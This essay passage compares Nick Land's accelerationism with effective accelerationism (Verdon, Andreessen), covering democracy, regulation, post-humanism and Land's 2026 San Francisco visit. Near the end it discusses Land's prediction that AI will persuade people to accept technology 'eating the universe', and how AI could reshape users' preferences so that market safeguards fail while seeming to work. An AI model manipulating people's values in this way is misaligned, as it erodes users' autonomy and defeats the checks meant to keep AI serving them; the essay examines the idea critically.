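Verdon's remarks on democracy sometimes recall Land's complaint that it moves resources away from productive people. He told Fridman that wealth works rather like a vote, because people who invest well get more to invest, while politicians win elections by speaking well on television. But Land wrote approvingly of Yarvin's proposal to run states like businesses, whereas Verdon mainly fears the concentration of power. He wants a right to own AI computing power, modelled on the Second Amendment's right to bear arms, partly because he thinks a monopoly on AI would destroy democracy. Andreessen doesn't share Land's hostility to democracy at all, and writes that strong liberal democracies safeguard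 liberty and peace.

### What has changed since 2022

Verdon has softened towards government. In 2022 he and Bayeslord wrote that controlling a complex society accurately from the top was "practically impossible". In 2023 he told Fridman that he would support work on AI safety if nobody else were doing it, and that e/acc pushed hard in one direction in order to restore a balance. In 2026 he said his views had evolved from pure decentralisation, and that a little central control was useful. He cited the Federal Reserve as a model, saying it makes one choice for the whole economy and leaves the rest to companies. He also allowed that AI might need some regulation, though he thought none was best for now.

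His views on humans haven't softened much. "Accelerate or die" is at least as harsh as anything in the *Notes*, and he still compares human-centred morality to geocentrism.

Verdon told Hsu that Beff Jezos began as an "instrumental character". Because social media rewards extremes, he said, he took the position furthest from the AI safety movement's to pull the debate towards the middle. That is a fair reason to discount many of his most extreme tweets, but it is harder to discount what he said at length, in person and under his own name, about unmodified humans dying out.

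### The complaint that e/acc is too tame

Some of Land's readers have the opposite objection, that e/acc has kept his slogans and thrown away everything interesting. Mattie Colquhoun, who edited the last lectures of the former CCRU member Mark Fisher, discussed the movement on the podcast Acid Horizon. The hosts echoed this complaint in the episode's title, *Effective Accelerationism: Nick Land for Tech Bros*.

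Lê describes two popular versions of accelerationism, the white supremacist one that the Christchurch gunman wrote about in 2019 and the cheerful one of Silicon Valley, and thinks that both get Land wrong. On his reading, Land has always wanted to attack human narcissism, our habit of treating the universe as though it revolved around us. Around 1988 Land thought that an uprising against capitalism would do this best. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism itself would do it better, because its technology might produce an intelligence that replaced ours. He valued capitalism for this reason and had no interest in whether it made people richer.

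If that is right, Andreessen has reversed Land's position. Land describes the financier as a part in a machine, whereas Andreessen admires the "great technologists and industrialists", calls people the apex predator and promises that lightning works for us, which is very far from an attack on human narcissism.

The charge fits Verdon less well. Lê quotes Andreessen's pro-human passage and treats it as the view of the whole movement, but Verdon shares some of the attitude that Lê finds in Land. He told Hsu that wanting to live forever involves some "egocentrism", and he told Fridman that he was "for death", because old people, companies and empires have to make room for new ones. He wants longer lives and would upload his mind if he could, so he isn't indifferent to himself, but he doesn't think that he or his species is the best the universe can do.

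Verdon differs from Land more in what he tells people to do. When Lê says in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* that asking whether one is for or against the process misses the point, Land answers, "Totally", though elsewhere he has recommended more capitalism. Verdon tells young people to find the work that will do most to move civilisation up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use, from all the sunlight that reaches a planet to the output of a star and then a galaxy.

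### On the same side about AI

Land and e/acc both oppose slowing AI down, whatever they think of humans. According to Monica Sobchak in The Spectator, Land's accelerationism meant speeding up capitalism through deregulation and smaller government, and Andreessen and Verdon want much the same. Lê credits tech figures close to e/acc with helping Donald Trump win in 2024 through donations and memes. Trump then announced Stargate, a joint venture meant to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029.

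But a shared position is evidence that e/acc descends from Land only if e/acc was unlikely to reach it without him. Opposition to regulation fails this test. Andreessen cites Hayek for the argument that planners know too little, and the list of patron saints includes many free-market economists. He also invests in technology companies, and Verdon runs one. People in their position would probably oppose AI regulation even if Land had never written anything.

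Verdon's indifference to biology is more unusual, but it too could have come from someone other than Land. Hans Moravec, whom Land drew on in the 1990s, already expected machines to take over from biological humans. Émile Torres argued in Truthdig that e/acc and effective altruism belong to one family of techno-utopian movements, and that they have more in common than is apparent from their quarrel. If Torres is right, e/acc may resemble Land on this point because both drew on the same older hopes about machines.

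The reasons for opposing a slowdown also matter, because they determine when someone would change their mind. Andreessen calls slowing AI a form of murder because he thinks it prevents AI from saving lives. If it became clear that AI was killing more people than it saved, he would have to stop to be consistent with his own argument, but Land would not.

A critic can answer that by then it might be too late, and that someone who builds Land's future by accident has still built it. This is a good reason to worry about e/acc. But if practical effect were enough for inheritance, anyone who sped up AI would be Land's heir, whatever they believed. That would include the AI safety movement if Verdon is right that people who warned about AI helped to start the present boom, by describing human-level machines so vividly that the heads of AI labs decided such a product would be worth building.

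## What Land has said about e/acc

Land has said very little about e/acc beyond posting "I like e/acc" on X in August 2023. Mother Jones, which reported the post, added that Land knew his approval risked "cursing" the movement. He presumably meant that his far-right reputation could rub off on it, which may be one reason he hasn't said more. Two magazines interviewed him about AI and Silicon Valley in autumn 2025, but neither reported any comment on e/acc.

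In the post, Land was approving of Jezos, Bayeslord and the accounts around them, while Jezos was still anonymous. The post came two months before Andreessen's manifesto, so Land wasn't endorsing its promise that humans will always be the masters of technology. He gave no reason for his approval. He might have liked their post-humanism, their jokes or just the call to go faster. His other recent remarks suggest the call to go faster would have been enough, although none of them is about e/acc.

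### Which way the influence runs

In October 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn said on Tucker Carlson's show that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". Land responded about a week later in Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*. He said he had "no idea" whether Flynn was right and wasn't in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He also thought Flynn and Carlson had the direction of influence backwards when they imagined that a strange idea of his had passed into Silicon Valley. "That stuff is coming back to us," he said, meaning that it comes from the future.

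Taken literally, this would mean that e/acc inherits nothing from Land, since a future machine intelligence is the source of both. Few readers will accept that, but a weaker version is more plausible. People who build systems that nobody fully understands, in a market that rewards whoever builds fastest, may come to think like Land without having read him. This can't fully explain the resemblance, though, because the phrase "technocapital singularity" in e/acc's founding text came from Land's earlier writing.

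Tech figures close to e/acc did not get their political strategy from Land. In 2013 he wanted people who shared his aims to give up on politics and look for a way out of it, as he had by moving to China. The tech figures instead helped to win a presidential election. Land told Compact that Trump's return was "a shock" that had sent him "back to the drawing board", and he claimed no "prophetic vindication" from it.

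### Allies with a different destination

Land considers anyone who wants to speed up capitalism an ally, and he doesn't much mind why they want it. He explained this to Lê while discussing communists in a conversation probably from early 2026. Some communists, including a writer who posts under the name Jehu, want markets to develop as fast as possible because they expect this to make human labour obsolete and leave everyone with free time. Land has theoretical quibbles with them, but if they recommend acceleration, he said, "then I'm your brother". Likewise, he loves Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, the French philosophers from whom he learnt a great deal, only to the extent that they are accelerationists.

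E/acc passes this test easily, so Land's approval is weak evidence that it shares his doctrine. A future in which people enjoy their leisure while machines do the work is very far from "Meltdown". If Land can call Jehu a brother, he can like e/acc and still think it is wrong about where technology leads. Critics of e/acc may not find this reassuring, since Land has little reason to mind his allies' hopes if he doesn't expect them to affect the result.

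Land judges opponents in much the same way. Lê suggested that if capitalism is an artificial intelligence, then politics is an AI safety project, in which social democracy and fascism try to make the AI serve some other purpose and communism tries to switch it off. Land agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous".

Verdon also believes that capitalism is an AI, but he doesn't draw this conclusion. He approves of the Federal Reserve, whereas Land, who complains of a "Keynesian monstrosity", would presumably see a central bank as another restraint. Verdon's view is more convincing. Airlines sell more tickets because regulators ground unsafe planes, so a safety rule can slow one product and still help an industry grow.

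Land also thinks the public debate about AI rests on beliefs that can't all be true. *The AI Trilemma*, jamie247's summary of an earlier part of the same conversation, lists three: that advanced AI will inevitably cause human extinction, that we may already live in a simulation, and that human action can still decide the outcome. Land's example in Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* is Elon Musk, who has warned that AI might destroy humanity and also said we probably live in a simulation.

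Land's argument would help e/acc if it worked, because the movement has the same opponents, but the beliefs are easier to combine than he thinks. A reader commenting under the summary points out that people who fear extinction usually think it would happen only if somebody built the AI first, so everyone is still free not to build it. The danger would also be real to people inside a simulation, because they could still die.

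### Whether anyone could stop it

Verdon says nobody has the power to stop progress, but Land sometimes sounds less sure. He told Lê that all human societies work to keep capitalism from breaking out, and that China was "stupendously good" at this until foreign powers humiliated it. On his account, capitalism first broke out in northern Italy because the city-states couldn't agree on what they wanted, so a military engineer could take an invention from one city to the next until somebody bought it. Land fears that if the West collapsed and China had no competitors, China would suppress capitalism again.

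This argument is close to the case for an international agreement to slow AI. A dominant empire is different from a treaty, but both would work by leaving no rival to keep developing AI. Land accepts that this could happen and dreads it.

But in the same conversation, he said that capitalism "has already taken the future". He compared the conflict to Calvinism, the branch of Protestantism in which God has settled everything in advance and people still have to choose. Lê proposed that people can't get off the track but can use politics to go faster or slower along it, and Land thought this was exactly right. This makes his claim about agency milder than it was in "Meltdown" and brings him closer to Verdon, although Land lets people choose only the speed, not the direction. He admitted that the problem is unresolved. His working rule is to start from providence and treat human agency as the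 part that needs explaining.

### Acceleration without optimism

In October 2025 Land told Sobchak that acceleration "isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached". She had asked him about Trump, the Democrats and social media as well as AI, and he was mostly describing institutions that fall apart faster than anyone can follow. So the remark may not apply to the growth of AI, which he sounded much happier about that autumn. He told Compact that large language models were a triumph of liberal technology, because engineers train them instead of programming them from the top down.

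Verdon and Bayeslord, who distrust central control, would probably like that description. But one company can still own a model that is decentralised internally, and Verdon fears that kind of monopoly most.

When Sobchak asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, Land replied that these were "emotional categories that don't apply here". Andreessen, by contrast, put optimism in the title of his manifesto. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona notes this difference in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* and says Land would firmly deny being an optimist. That doesn't necessarily make Land a pessimist. People who call themselves optimists about technology usually expect it to turn out well for somebody, but Land doesn't judge the process by its effects on people.

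Land and e/acc's founders give similar advice on one point. Land told Sobchak that people can't command the process but can "move with it", and he calls this cooperation "alignment", reversing the word's usual meaning. Jezos and Bayeslord likewise tell people to follow the will of the universe, and Verdon has asked how to align human culture with machines. But unlike Land, Verdon also tells people what they stand to gain, such as longer lives and a civilisation that spreads to the stars.

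### The San Francisco visit

Early in 2026, Land made his first public appearance in the United States in about ten years. Richard Craib, whose hedge fund Numerai uses AI to make its trades, had flown him to San Francisco. The founder of the image-generation company Midjourney hosted a party for Land at a mansion, and about a hundred people came. According to *The New Yorker*, many of those who gathered around him at a fire pit afterwards said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Land was delighted with the city. He called what was happening there "holy, holy, holy capitalism", and he particularly admired a Numerai employee who was working as hard as he could to automate his own job.

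At the party, people from the AI industry asked what the point of politics or of having children was if humanity was doomed. Their questions suggest that they don't share Land's beliefs. The reporter was struck by how unsure they seemed of the world they were building. They admired Land, but they sounded more worried than hopeful that he was right.

The musician Grimes, who has explored accelerationist ideas in her songs, asked whether people could turn AI towards human ends once it could improve itself without their help, or whether it would eat the universe. She said she felt an urge to "make it stop". Land predicted that "A.I. will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

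This answer conflicts with e/acc more sharply than Land's remarks about optimism do. Grimes asked whether machines could serve human ends, and Land replied, in effect, that human ends will change to suit the machines. Verdon expects markets to keep AI friendly because people drop the systems they don't like. If Land is right, that safeguard could fail while seeming to work, because customers would still choose freely among systems that were changing what they like.

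In podcasts quoted by d'Ancona, Land suggests how this might happen. He says that language models are stunningly good at the emotional work people had expected to keep for themselves. He expects people in distress to confide in them, and families to buy robots to look after elderly relatives when the alternative is bankruptcy. A person who had confided in a machine for years might well take its view of the universe seriously.

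But the prediction gives Grimes no reason to stop objecting. Someone who knows that a cult would make them love its leader has a good reason to stay away, and certainty that this would happen makes the danger worse. Andreessen would have to agree, since he defends the machine because it works for us. Verdon's position is more awkward. He thinks people have good reasons to set aside their preference for humanity, and he wants them to do so. If they did it after years of talking to an AI, he would need a way to tell whether it had given them good reasons or had just worn them down.
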